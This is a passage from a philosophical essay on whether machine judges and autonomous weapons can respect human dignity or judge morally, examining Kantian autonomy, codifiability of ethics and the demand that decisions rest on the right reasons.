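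Susienka argues that a machine would treat all defendants alike without recognising any of them, and that this is not the same as treating them as equals. She wants the judge to see the defendant as a human being of equal worth who is, for the moment, in the judge's power.

It is not entirely clear what this weight is. Susienka sometimes describes it as a feeling, and says that a person who makes a life-changing decision ought to be moved by it. But an experienced surgeon may have trained herself to stay calm, and most patients are probably glad of it. A judge who lies awake over one sentence and sleeps soundly after the next has not obviously shown the second defendant less respect. Perhaps the weight is better understood as something a judge accepts, by considering what eighteen months will do to this man and still deciding that he must serve them. Losing sleep may be evidence that she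 has done so.

Susienka also objects that machines judge people by statistics. "I deserve a judgment about my case", she writes, and not a report about people who resemble her in a few ways. This is a fair objection to a risk score based on a defendant's postcode. It also applies to the algorithms that set grades from past performance and averages when pupils in the UK and elsewhere in Europe could not sit their exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. Ulgen complains that this reduced pupils to mere statistics. Even a pupil who received the grade she would have earned might feel that nobody had looked at her work.

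She would have had the same complaint, though, if clerks had worked out the averages by hand. The objection also does not apply to a machine like the one in the second court, which reads the man's whole file and gives reasons specific to him, regardless of the statistics used to build it.

### The dignity of those who decide

Susienka also thinks that judges, doctors and citizens degrade their own dignity when they hand grave decisions to a machine, because the formula of humanity covers one's own person as well as everyone else's. They keep the worth that Kant had in mind, but they may become less able to live in a way worthy of it. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracies start to break down when people lose a sense of effective responsibility for their society. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to a defendant may begin to ask whether the law is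 right, but nobody in the courtroom has to face that question if a machine applies the law.

Much of this is a prediction that people who delegate moral decisions will become worse at making them. That would be a bad result, and a country could watch for it and try to prevent it, for instance by keeping a share of cases for human judges. Brownsword has a similar worry. He thinks people express their dignity when they freely choose to do the right thing, and that a culture of relying on smart machines might damage the conditions in which they learn to do so. He recommends that international agencies monitor the effects and take precautions. That is a sensible way to manage a risk, but it would be an odd response if every sentence passed by a machine were a wrong in itself.

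Part of the claim does not depend on predictions. Kant thought that a man who neglects his talents fails in a duty to himself, even if he enjoys being idle. But he considered this a wide duty, which leaves some choice about when and how to fulfil it. A citizen who votes, serves on a committee and brings up children has plenty of occasions for moral judgment, and it is hard to see why she must also take part in sentencing. In any case, this claim gives the second man no grounds to complain on his own behalf, because the dignity at stake is not his.

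### Death by algorithm

Much of the debate about machines and dignity has concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that such weapons would violate the dignity of their targets even if they obeyed the laws of war as well as soldiers do. As Sharkey reports, he thought they reduce the target to an object to be destroyed, with no chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. Heyns also thought the people in whose name the machine kills lose dignity, because they give up the chance to make a moral decision. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that nobody should take a human life without an informed and considered human judgment.

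The dignity argument has a practical advantage for campaigners against autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, note that if the case for a ban rests on the weapons' inability to tell civilians from combatants, the weapons become acceptable once they can. An objection based on dignity would still apply. But Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, points out that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question, and several critics doubt that anyone has found the independent reason the objection needs.

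The most common reply is that ordinary weapons show no respect either, since a shell does not understand what is at stake for the soldier it kills. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a machine or a human combatant does the killing. They also ask whether the objections to autonomous weapons differ from those to long-distance weapons that people guide.

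Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, ties dignity closely to basic human rights. His list, which Sharkey sets out, includes the rights not to be severely humiliated and not to be used merely as a means to other people's ends. He accepts that autonomous weapons could violate civilians' dignity by making them live in dread, but remote-controlled missiles and drones could do that too. He does not accept that having a machine make the decision is demeaning in itself. He also complains that people call anything immoral an offence against dignity, which weakens the word.

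*Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, reaches a similar conclusion by considering two meanings of dignity. If dignity rests on autonomy, any force that harms a person interferes with it. If it is a kind of noble rank, being killed by a lesser being might be an affront, but opponents of autonomous weapons do not argue that. Bernhard Koch goes further in *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics*, in Ethik und Militär, and asks whether precise weapons that kill at once might be preferable, on grounds of dignity, to crude ones that leave people to die slowly.

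Sharkey believes that autonomous weapons offend against human dignity, but that other weapons do too. She would rather base a ban mainly on the machines' inability to tell civilians from combatants or to weigh a military advantage against the harm to bystanders. She doubts that they will ever have the understanding these judgments require. If they did, her main objection would no longer apply, so it does not help the second man, whose machine judges as well as a person.

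The comparison with shells is slightly flawed, because somebody decides to fire a shell and may know whom it will kill. The objection to autonomous weapons is that nobody decides about the person who dies, but that is also true of much ordinary warfare. A gunner who shells a wood at night doesn't know who is in it, and a soldier who lays a landmine may be dead before anyone steps on it. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on a feature that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always contrary to dignity. They could condemn the gunner and the landmine too, but then their objection would no longer be to machines in particular.

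The wrong may also lie mostly in the killing. If a weapon kills a child, her parents' complaint about her death is far more serious than any about who or what chose the target. If it kills a soldier whom the other side was entitled to kill, his enemies did not owe him a hearing or need to know his name. But a court does owe a defendant individual attention, and if he deserves his eighteen-month sentence, no greater wrong obscures the question of how the court regarded him. The argument from dignity may therefore be stronger against machine judges than against autonomous weapons, although it is best known from the debate about those weapons.

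### The official who never opens the file

An official decides which families may stay in the country. She has two hundred files a day, and she approves the thick ones and refuses the thin ones without opening any of them. Because families with good claims happen to send more documents, her decisions are as accurate as those of a colleague who reads every page.

The official is able to understand what deportation would mean for a family, but she does not try to. If the second premise is right, her decisions show no more respect than a machine's would, so having a human decide is not enough to ensure respect.

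One might reply that she could at least have opened the file. A family might plead with her at the counter, and she might look up. That chance has some value, and it is close to what Heyns meant by appealing to the enemy's humanity.

But the official's ability doesn't help a family if she never opens their file, and her employers may have arranged the office so that she cannot use that ability. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that whatever serves as an element in a machine "is in fact an element in the machine". He meant people, and *Crimes of dispassion* applies the remark to modern systems for choosing military targets.

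In one way the official is worse than a machine. She owed the family her attention and withheld it, whereas a machine that understands nothing has no attention to withhold. The second man therefore can't complain that the machine snubbed him, only about the people who sent him to it. Whether they showed him disrespect seems to depend on their reasons. They did if they thought a man like him was not worth a judge's time. If they chose the machine so that his case would be heard two years sooner, they showed him more consideration than the official showed the family.

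Having a human sign off on the machine's ruling does not help much either. Susienka considers a system in which people check the output and can override it, but she doubts they often would, given the pressure to go along with it. A judge who approved rulings as quickly as an official stamps files would not be bearing the weight of deciding them.

The argument from dignity therefore implies that the person is owed attention, which must come from a human only if nothing else can give it. Where hurried people now decide without giving that attention, an accurate machine would take away little except the chance that one of them might give it. If machines dealt with the routine cases, judges might have more time for the defendants who face prison. Susienka accepts that someone whom the courts have treated with bias might prefer a machine, and that using one may sometimes be the best option overall.

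Her argument that grave decisions need a human still depends on the third premise, that a machine cannot attend to a person in the right way. She holds that AI systems pursue goals but lack self-consciousness and emotion, and do not share human vulnerability. Yet a machine that reads every page of a man's file, notices that he looks after a sick mother and shortens his sentence has, in one sense, attended to him more closely than many judges would. It may still not understand why his mother's illness matters.

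## Kant's argument from autonomy: whether a machine can judge morally

A machine might shorten a man's sentence because his mother is ill, as a good judge might. Whether the machine has made a moral judgment depends on what moral judgment is. In a broad sense, someone makes a *moral judgment* when she reaches a view on what is right in a particular case by appreciating the reasons that bear on it. Kant's account is more demanding, because he thought only a being that gives itself the moral law can judge morally. If he was right, and if no machine can give itself a law, then a court that leaves sentencing to a machine hands down sentences that nobody has judged to be right.

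### The honest shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork*, Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. The shopkeeper does this because a reputation for honesty is good for trade, so Kant says he acts *in conformity with duty* but not *from duty*. A shopkeeper who acts from duty charges the fair price because it is right, and would keep charging it even if he lost money. Kant says only the second shopkeeper's honesty has moral worth.

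The calculating shopkeeper complies with the rule about fair prices in Tasioulas's sense, since he lets it guide him every day. But in Kant's view, he lacks the right reason for following it.

Kant tells us to find out what duty requires by testing our *maxims*, the principles on which we act. The best-known form of the *categorical imperative* is to act only on a maxim that you can also will as a universal law. A man who borrows money on a false promise fails this test. If everyone in need made such promises, nobody would believe them and he could not get his loan, so he cannot will that everyone act as he does.

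Any rational being can work this out for herself and see that it binds her, without waiting for an order. Kant calls this *autonomy*, from the Greek words for self and law. She does not choose what the law requires, just as someone adding up a bill does not choose the total. In a chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (Kim and Schönecker, 2022), Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker adopt a reading on which we are the source of the moral law's authority over us but do not write the law itself. They point out that engineers use the word in a weaker sense, calling a robot autonomous if it can learn from what it perceives instead of relying entirely on what its designers built in.

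The opposite of autonomy is *heteronomy*, in which a person's will takes its law from something other than itself, such as an object the person wants or a power the person fears. Kant's example is a man who thinks he ought not to lie if he wants to keep his reputation. His rule depends on that wish, so he has no reason to follow it when nobody will find out. An autonomous person thinks she ought not to lie even then. Kant counts a person's own desires as outside influences because they do not come from reason.

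### The turnspit

In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant attacked the popular view that an action is free if its causes lie inside the person, in her own thoughts and desires. He called this a "wretched subterfuge". If earlier events produced her thoughts, and still earlier events produced those, then the chain leads back to things that are no longer in her power. She would be no freer than a clock that moves its own hands, or a turnspit that rotates meat over a fire by itself once someone has wound it up.

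Kant took from Leibniz the idea of an *automaton spirituale*, which is moved by ideas, as opposed to an *automaton materiale*, which is moved by matter. He also mentioned Jacques de Vaucanson, who had built a mechanical flute player and a mechanical duck that appeared to digest its food. Kant thought that if all the causes of our actions lay in time, a human being would be a "thinking automaton", one of Vaucanson's figures with self-consciousness added, and the ultimate cause of her actions would lie in "a foreign hand".

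Lee (2026), in *The Thinking Machine*, applies these remarks to AI and thinks that a language model may still be a thinking automaton. Its outputs come from complex calculations and can surprise its designers, but being complex and unpredictable does not make it free. People chose its architecture, data and instructions, and training adjusts it towards an objective it has no power to authorise. Kant, however, was writing about people. He wanted to show what we would be if all the causes of our actions lay in time, and he thought we have more freedom than the turnspit only because, in some way, not all of them do.

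### The argument in steps

With these ideas, the Kantian argument against machine judges runs as follows:

1. To judge morally is to judge by a law that one gives oneself.
2. A machine's ends and standards come from the people who build, train and use it.
3. A being whose ends and standards come from others does not give itself a law.
4. So a machine can produce the outputs of moral judgment, but it cannot judge morally.
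5. Some tasks, such as passing sentence, call for moral judgment itself and not only its outputs.
6. So there is a reason not to give those tasks to a machine, however good its outputs are.

This is a pro tanto process reason. Manna and Nath (2021) support the claim about a machine's ends in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. They say that a programmer chooses which values to put into the machine, usually with the user's happiness in view. The machine therefore follows what Kant calls *hypothetical imperatives*, which tell someone what to do if she wants a certain result. Manna and Nath have in mind rules that a programmer writes, but developers of language models rely much more on training and often cannot say exactly what a model has learned. Benossi and Bernecker think this makes no difference, because a moral law that a machine learned from experience would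 still come from an "alien hand".

Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology at Erasmus University Rotterdam, has drawn new attention to the argument with *Kant Machine* (2026). He opposes tests like the one Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, describe a moral version, in which the conversation is about right and wrong and a machine that passes counts as a moral agent. Hui wants to replace imitation with a "Kantian Moral Test", which Roome (2026), in *Book Review*, describes as a test of whether a machine can genuinely give itself a moral law. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui*, Hui thinks it cannot, because a machine always follows rules that someone else has imposed on it and so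 by definition lacks Kantian autonomy.

Hui's critics do not claim that today's machines would pass. Lee objects that Hui makes machines seem closer to autonomy than they are. In Hui's history of machines, mechanical execution develops into feedback, feedback into learning, and learning into reflection, which opens up the possibility of technical autonomy. Lee replies that these operations resemble one another only in that each returns to an earlier state. A system can repeatedly compare its output with a standard without giving that standard any authority. Roome objects instead that Hui presents moral reasoning as happening almost entirely inside one mind, whereas people learn to judge slowly and in the company of others. Roome worries less about a machine becoming conscious than about overburdened people leaving their moral thinking to a fluent machine.

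A simpler difficulty is that if machines lack autonomy by definition, there is no point in testing one, because we already know the result. The test would also be hard to apply to humans. Kant thought we can never be certain that anyone, ourselves included, has acted from duty, because hidden self-interest may have played a part. The man in the first court has to trust that his judge was not influenced by her hopes of promotion.

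### Where a judge's ends come from

A human judge's ends also come from outside her. Her hunger and sympathy came from nature, her parents taught her to share, and she learned to care about precedent in law school. If no one whose ends come from outside can give herself a law, then neither can she, and the argument rules out human judges as well as machines.

A Kantian can answer that what matters is whether the judge can examine and change the ends she has been given. *Rational autonomy* is the capacity to step back from one's inclinations, weigh reasons for ends as well as means, and decide accordingly. Suppose the judge's parents brought her up to believe whatever a police officer says. She can notice this habit, ask whether it is fair to defendants, and drop it. Sanwoolu (2025) gives the example of a child who always tells the truth because a parent has forbidden lying. The child does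 not yet understand why lying is wrong, so Kant would not consider her a full moral agent. But nobody concludes that getting her honesty from a parent prevents her from ever becoming one.

This answer preserves the human judge's autonomy, but it also weakens the case against the machine. The critic can no longer just point out that people built and trained the machine, and must show that it cannot step back from what they gave it. A language model can already write a sensible criticism of its instructions or its developer's values, and it sometimes refuses a request. The critic may say that it does so only because of its training, which may be true, but people also learn to question their upbringing partly through a good upbringing.

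A better reply is that a model's criticism of its own values usually doesn't change the model. As Lee notes, a deployed model typically doesn't modify the parameters it got from training. It may criticize its values and then keep acting on them, whereas the judge who drops her habit judges differently afterward. This is a real difference, though engineers might be able to remove it. Benossi and Bernecker say that robots "seem unable" to make the moral law valid for themselves. They may be right, but the fact that somebody made the robots is not enough to show that they can't do this.

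### Freedom outside time

Another common argument against machines being free is that they are physical objects, so the laws of physics determine what they do. In his own chapter of the 2022 collection, Schönecker briefly argues that morality requires freedom from natural causes, and that practical reason, the power to know and will the good, has that freedom. Computers lack it, he argues, so no computer has practical reason. Adding randomness would not make them free, because freedom for Kant also means determining oneself, and a being that acts by chance does not determine itself.

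But Kant thought that natural causes determine human actions just as thoroughly. He wrote that if we knew all of a man's motives and circumstances, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse and still maintain that he was free. He reconciled the two claims by distinguishing things as they appear to us, in space and time, from things as they are in themselves. As an appearance, a theft follows necessarily from what came before it. But the thief as he is in himself is not in time, so nothing precedes his decision, and he can truly say that he could have chosen not to steal.

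Few philosophers now accept this solution, and Kant admitted that it was hard to explain clearly. But anyone who relies on it cannot prove a machine unfree by pointing to its circuits. An engineer who traced every step the machine took to reach eighteen months would have described an appearance, and so would a neuroscientist who did the same for the judge. On Kant's theory, we do not know what the machine or the judge is in itself.

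Having a maker does not settle whether a machine can judge morally either. Kant considered the objection that God created us and must therefore be the real cause of our actions. He replied that creation concerns things in themselves and not their appearances in time, so it makes no difference to our freedom. He was not thinking of engineers, who only rearrange existing matter. But parents do something similar, and although Kant admitted elsewhere that he could not conceive how a physical act produces a free being, he did not infer that children are unfree.

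None of this is a reason to believe that a machine *is* free, since one could say as much for a turnspit. Kant thinks we have reason to believe that we ourselves are free because we are aware of duty. He imagines a man whose prince threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an innocent person. The man may not know whether he would be brave enough to refuse, but he knows that he ought to, and so he knows that he could. But each of us is directly aware of duty only in our own case. Schönecker quotes a passage in which Kant says that we think of others as thinking beings only by transferring our own self-consciousness to them. We do this readily with other people, who are much like us, and the question is whether a machine is enough like us for us to do the same with it.

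Kant did not think that a being had to be human to judge morally. Manna and Nath quote his statement that the moral law is "not limited to human beings only" but applies to every finite being with reason and will. The argument from autonomy therefore supports human judges only as long as no other rational beings can be appointed. If a rational Martian took over the first court, defendants could not use this argument to object.

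The *Groundwork* may offer another argument that a machine could judge morally. Kant says that a being that can act only *under the idea of freedom* is really free for practical purposes, and that the moral law binds it just as if someone had proved it free. A judge choosing between a sentence of twelve months and one of eighteen has to treat the choice as hers, because she cannot simply wait to see which sentence physical causes will produce. If a machine also had to treat its choices as its own, the moral law would bind it too, and nobody would first have to settle what the machine is outside time.

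Some machines appear to deliberate, setting out the case for each possible sentence before choosing one. A machine might even write that the choice was its own. This would be weak evidence that it regards itself in any way at all, because language models learn from a vast amount of writing by people who thought their choices were their own, and we would expect such remarks either way. Kant also warned that a thinking automaton might be conscious of its own spontaneity and be deluded, but he meant this to apply to any being that exists only in time, and would have said the same of us if we were such beings.

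### Respect as a feeling

Schönecker thinks there is a separate argument in Kant, which people overlook because they take him for a pure rationalist. God, as Kant conceives of him, always wants what is right, so no command applies to him. Human beings often want something else, so for us the moral law is an "ought". We can work out what the law requires by reasoning, using the universalising test. On Schönecker's reading, however, it is only through a feeling of respect for the law that we know it *binds* us. Someone without this feeling could work out that the false promise fails the test and still not see why that should stop him from making it.

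To argue that computers lack the feeling of respect, Schönecker uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like, so the physical facts were not all the facts. There is also something it is like to have a feeling. Schönecker says we can know everything about what a computer is made of and how it works, and that there is nothing it is like to be one. He concludes that a computer cannot feel respect, cannot understand the categorical imperative, and has no practical reason.

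Jackson's story supports the claim that computers lack experience less well than it may seem to. Mary knew everything about how brains work, but she could not learn from her books what it is like to see red. If a complete physical description leaves out experience even when experience is there, then we cannot conclude from a complete description of a computer that the computer has no experience.

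Schönecker thinks computers are very unlikely to have feelings, because feeling seems to require great complexity. He allows that if minds evolved out of matter, one might somehow arise in a computer too, but he sees no more reason to attribute a mind to a computer than to a sewing machine. That comparison is weaker now that computers can discuss the *Groundwork*, although their fluency doesn't show that they feel, and we have no agreed way of testing a machine for feeling. Schönecker adds that even a computer with feelings could not feel respect, because respect comes from reason and reason is not part of nature. This argument again relies on Kant's view of freedom and shares all its difficulties.

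Schönecker also raises a problem about God, who has a perfectly good will without any feeling of respect. If feeling isn't necessary for God, it may not be necessary for a machine that always follows the moral law. Schönecker answers that God wills the good, while a computer does not will anything. This may be correct, but it makes the will decisive and implies that only beings with temptations need feeling. For Chakraborty and Bhuyan, a moral agent is someone who has been tempted by her inclinations and chosen the moral law instead, which a machine without inclinations cannot do. But a defendant might well prefer a judge who has no temptations.

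### Building a Kantian machine

Someone can accept that machines are not moral agents and still want them to follow Kant's principles. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) compares several ways a machine might reason from the categorical imperative, from simple deduction to a logic resembling belief revision. Sanwoolu later argued that AI can test whether maxims are universalisable without being the kind of agent Kant had in mind, much as a child can tell the truth out of obedience. Developers would impose moral constraints on the system but would not hold it morally accountable.

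In 2024, Sanwoolu tested the idea on Google's Gemini with the case of Harry, who bakes bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini proposed that Harry's maxim was to use the oven even though it wastes energy, and judged that he had acted unethically. When asked for other possible maxims, it suggested one based on his being unable to afford a better oven, and described that one as "trickier" to judge. Its verdict depended on how it described Harry's action, a problem that people applying Kant's test have always had too.

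Lee objects that a machine applying a programmed test has not given the test to itself. Sanwoolu agrees but does not think this matters for making AI behave well. For many purposes it clearly doesn't. A program that handles insurance claims should not deceive customers, and few of them will ask whether it is honest out of duty.

In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that trying to build a genuine Kantian agent is self-defeating. White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, presents the argument as a dilemma. A machine without autonomy would be a tool, not a moral agent. But if engineers did make the machine autonomous, it would be an end in itself, and they would have wronged it by creating it merely as a means to their own purposes. It would also be free to act immorally, which people who work on ethical machines don't want.

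White replies that creating such agents would not violate the categorical imperative, and that the imperative even requires it. One can doubt Tonkens's conclusion without going that far. Farmers have often had children partly because they needed help with the harvest. They do not treat a daughter *merely* as a means if they also raise her to lead her own life. Similarly, the makers of an autonomous machine might wrong it only if they went on using it as a tool.

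But a government would want to do that with a machine judge. If the judge had Kantian autonomy, it would also have dignity, and nobody could simply switch it on and hand it a backlog of cases. Someone would have to ask whether it was willing, and it might decline. Benossi and Bernecker note that robots with moral agency would have rights like ours, so we could no longer exploit them for dull and dangerous work. They think Kant's ethics permits us to prevent robots from becoming moral agents. A country that did so could go on using inexpensive machine judges, but the second man's complaint would remain.

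### What the shopkeeper owes the child

That complaint still depends on the claim that passing sentence requires moral judgment itself. Kant's shopkeeper example makes this claim harder to defend. The shopkeeper gives a child the right change, and Kant says that the customers are honestly served. The shopkeeper's motive may lower our opinion of him, but it gives the child nothing to complain about. If a machine imposes the right sentence without judging morally, perhaps the man it sentences has nothing to complain about either.

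Kant's philosophy of law seems to support this comparison. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he says the law can demand only that our outward conduct conform to duty, not that we act from duty. A state may punish a shopkeeper for cheating, but not for being honest out of self-interest. A Kantian could therefore hold that the state owes a defendant the correct sentence after a proper hearing, and that a machine can supply both.

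One reply is that the child came for sugar, whereas the court owed the man a judgment. A criminal sentence condemns what someone did as well as locking him up, and a machine that cannot recognise a wrong cannot condemn one, even if it can print the words of a condemnation. The people who set up the second court condemned fraud in general when they approved its rules, but they had never heard of this man or his excuses, so nobody has found that he deserves his eighteen months in prison.

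Kant's argument from autonomy seems to be the best defence of the claim that some decisions need a human, but it covers only decisions that pass a moral verdict on someone. A radiologist looking for a tumour does not have to give herself a moral law, and a machine that finds the tumour has done the whole job. Having a human judge is also not enough, because a judge who takes a bribe has the autonomy Kant ascribes to rational beings but still gives the defendant no moral judgment.

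## Judgment without rules and acting for the right reasons

A person does not have to accept Kant's theory of freedom to deny that machines judge. Some philosophers argue that no list of rules captures moral judgment, so nobody could program it into a machine. Others argue that a judge's sentence, even if correct, is defective if the judge did not reach it for the right reasons. The man in the second court could use either argument without having to say what the machine is outside time.

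### A rule for applying rules

The argument about rules goes back to a passage in Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Kant asks whether rules could teach what he calls the power of judgment, the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule.

Suppose that under sentencing guidelines, judges should be lenient with an offender who cares for a sick relative. One offender spends every evening with his sick mother, and a nurse looks after her during the day, so it is unclear whether he counts as her carer. The ministry could add that a carer is anyone who provides twenty hours of care a week, but then the judge has to decide whether sitting beside her while she sleeps is care. Another rule could settle that question, but the judge would have to apply that rule too. If applying a rule always required a further rule, nobody could apply any. People do apply rules, so at some point they must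 recognise that a case falls under a rule without using a further rule to decide.

Kant concluded that judgment is a talent, which people can practise but cannot learn from instruction. A doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them, because he lacks the talent or has not seen enough examples.

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill uses this regress to explain how principles guide action. A principle such as "help people in need" leaves open whom to help and how, and a more detailed version still leaves something open. Tasioulas notes that she therefore doubts there can be true algorithms for action, meaning instructions that fully settle how to carry them out. The instructions for long division come close, since they specify each digit to write, but an instruction to be lenient with carers leaves much more open.

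The regress seems sound, but it shows only that any judge, human or machine, needs some ability besides knowledge of the rules. A computer also stops the regress, since its circuits carry out an instruction without consulting another one about how to do so. This doesn't settle whether a machine could have the ability Kant had in mind. His remarks leave some room for it, because he thought that examples sharpen judgment, and developers now train models on more examples than any judge could read.

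### Trying to write morality down

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turned doubts about rules into an argument against autonomous weapons. The blog post Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets it out in three lines:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, that is, reducible to a complete list of principles.
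2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgment.

Purves and his co-authors focus mainly on the second premise. They rely partly on John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, there would be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that moral judgment does not use general principles at all. On his view, the same fact can count in favour of one action and against another. The pleasure an act gives is usually a reason to do it, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse.

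Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson's attempt to write morality down illustrates what McDowell meant. They proposed a machine in which neural networks would supply the facts and three principles, stated in formal logic, would assess them. The principles require an action to be possible in a world where everyone follows the same plan, to produce at least as much utility as any alternative, and to be consistent with other people's plans.

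McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, finds the principles too strict in some cases and too lax in others. They are too strict when two guests at a party both want the last slice of brie. The third principle forbids either guest to take it, because that would thwart the other's plan, although neither would do anything wrong. They are too lax if everyone in a society agrees that a self-driving car may swerve into one pedestrian to save two passengers. The car's action passes all three tests, but McDonald thinks it uses the pedestrian merely as a means. He would add Kant's formula of humanity, but doubts that a neural network could apply it. A network might learn to distinguish humans from everything else without learning what makes someone a person, or when using people becomes using them *merely* as means.

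The failure of three principles does not show that every list of principles would fail. But McDonald tests these principles by imagining a case and seeing that they give the wrong answer. If people can always do this, they know more about morality than their principles contain.

### What a trained model works from

The first premise seemed plausible when programmers wrote out a machine's behaviour by hand. Purves and his co-authors cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that a computer must rely on a list of separate instructions and that no such list could replicate the tacit knowledge people use. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that Purves and his co-authors ignore machine learning, in which a program works out its own principles from a large set of cases. Copying a human brain in silicon would not require anyone to state a moral principle either. Purves and his co-authors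 do consider copying a brain, but answer that only a small minority of thinkers are confident of it.

The objection about machine learning has become much stronger since 2015. A language model is still a program, and an engineer could in theory write down every step it takes. But the steps are additions and multiplications, and none of them is a rule that cruelty is wrong or that carers deserve leniency.

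The argument therefore relies on "codifiable" changing meaning between its premises. If the word means that someone can list the moral principles, the second premise may well be true, but the first is false because a trained model doesn't need such a list. If it means only that some exact set of instructions would produce the behaviour, the first premise is true, but McDowell's argument doesn't support the second. He doesn't rule out that an exact description of a good judge's brain might be such a set of instructions.

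In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) tries to extend the argument to machines that infer their principles from cases. He appeals to Alan Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Passamonti argues that this puts moral reasoning beyond such machines. But Turing's proof excludes only a method that works in every possible case, and human judges have no such method for moral questions either. They deliberate for as long as they reasonably can and then decide, and a machine could do the same.

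Training a machine instead of giving it written rules leaves another doubt, about what the machine responds to when it gets the right answer. Kant observed that hypothetical imperatives leave out whether the end is good, so a physician's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's for killing him are of equal worth. Nagl (2022), in *Digital Technology*, thinks algorithms remain imperatives of this kind even when they adapt to new data.

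### The soldier without moral reasons

In their second argument, Purves and his co-authors grant that a weapon might always choose the targets a good soldier would choose. A fighter can make an empirical mistake, such as taking a shepherd for a sniper, or a practical one, such as firing too late. They accept that machines may make fewer mistakes of both kinds. But they think a machine would still go wrong morally, because it would not act for the right reasons.

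They compare an autonomous weapon with two human soldiers who kill only lawful targets. One is a racist who joins a just war because he longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. The other is a sociopath who cannot feel the force of any moral reason. Most of us would not want an army to recruit either man. They argue that a machine takes nothing as a reason for anything, so a country that deploys autonomous weapons is doing something like sending sociopaths to fight its wars. They describe this as a strong pro tanto reason against the weapons, which a large enough moral improvement could outweigh.

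Philosophical Disquisitions uses an invented comparison to test how much it could take to outweigh the value of moral judgment. If a soldier with sound moral judgment hits the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine with none does so 5% of the time, it is hard to prefer the soldier. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued along these lines since 2009. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* endorses his main point that human combatants commit war crimes frighteningly often and a machine need only do better than the average soldier.

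Those comparisons drop the assumption of equal performance, so they show only that the reason can be outweighed. To judge whether it exists at all, we have to look at the two soldiers, who are objectionable in different ways. The racist acts for a terrible reason, whereas a machine does not hate anyone. The sociopath is more like a machine, but some of our unease about him is surely fear of what he would do if his orders were bad or nobody was watching. If we suppose he would never do anything a decent soldier would not, I think some unease remains, but not much.

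The argument also has an odd consequence, which its authors accept. The objection applies to a clever landmine that spares civilians but not to an ordinary one that kills whoever steps on it, because only the clever mine would be choosing whom to kill, and it would do so without having the right reasons. They answer that the clever mine might still be better overall. It plainly would be, and few people would be even slightly reluctant to replace the ordinary mine with it.

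### From a ruling to its reasons

The argument is stronger in court, because a court is supposed to give a defendant its reasons, while an army does not normally explain itself to the people it attacks. Tasioulas examines in four steps what this requires of a machine.

First, an explanation must exist and be available. A company may keep its algorithm secret to protect its property or to stop people from gaming it, and sometimes even the designers cannot say why the system decided as it did. Second, the person concerned must be able to understand the explanation. A defendant would take little comfort in an explanation that only a specialist in machine learning could follow.

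The third step is that the explanation must *justify* the decision. Tasioulas's example is a program that distinguished pictures of wolves from pictures of huskies largely by checking for snow, so its answers could be right for a reason that had nothing to do with the animals. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who described the program in 2016, had chosen the training pictures to produce this fault and see whether an explanation would expose it. A legal example is Lex Machina, a system that apparently predicts the results of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do. It uses data about more than 100,000 past cases, including the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claims. A litigant who asked why he had lost would not accept the name of his law firm as a justification, even if it had helped the system predict the result.

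The last step of the argument is that the justification must have *caused* the decision, and Posner doubted that this is true of language models. In some cases a separate system writes the explanation. Tasioulas compares a justification that played no part in the decision to fool's gold. He wants the defendant to know that the decision's agreement with the law was not a coincidence.

Better engineering or a disclosure law could solve many of the problems at the first two steps. The husky program also makes an ordinary mistake, because it will label a husky photographed in snow as a wolf. A judge that worked this way would make mistakes too, so the equal-performance assumption excludes it. To find out whether reasons matter apart from mistakes, we need a case in which the wrong reason never leads to a wrong result.

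Suppose that every defendant in the country who looks after a sick parent happens to use the same charity's lawyers, and that nobody else does. A machine has learned to take six months off a sentence when it detects the charity's letterhead. All its sentences are correct. A man who looks after his sick mother gets the eighteen months he deserves instead of twenty-four, but the machine shortened his sentence because of the letterhead, not because he cares for her. If he had used another lawyer, he would have been given the full twenty-four months.

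I think he has a complaint, even though no result is wrong, because the court considered his stationery when it was supposed to consider his mother. So the demand for right reasons is a process reason, and it doesn't depend on Kant's claims about freedom.

However, this complaint is about one machine, not machines in general. The court's engineers could resubmit the man's file twice, once with a different letterhead and once with the mother left out. If the sentence changes only in the second test, the machine is responding to the right fact. A machine could pass many such tests, and its critics would then have to say what is still missing.

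### The Syntax Monster

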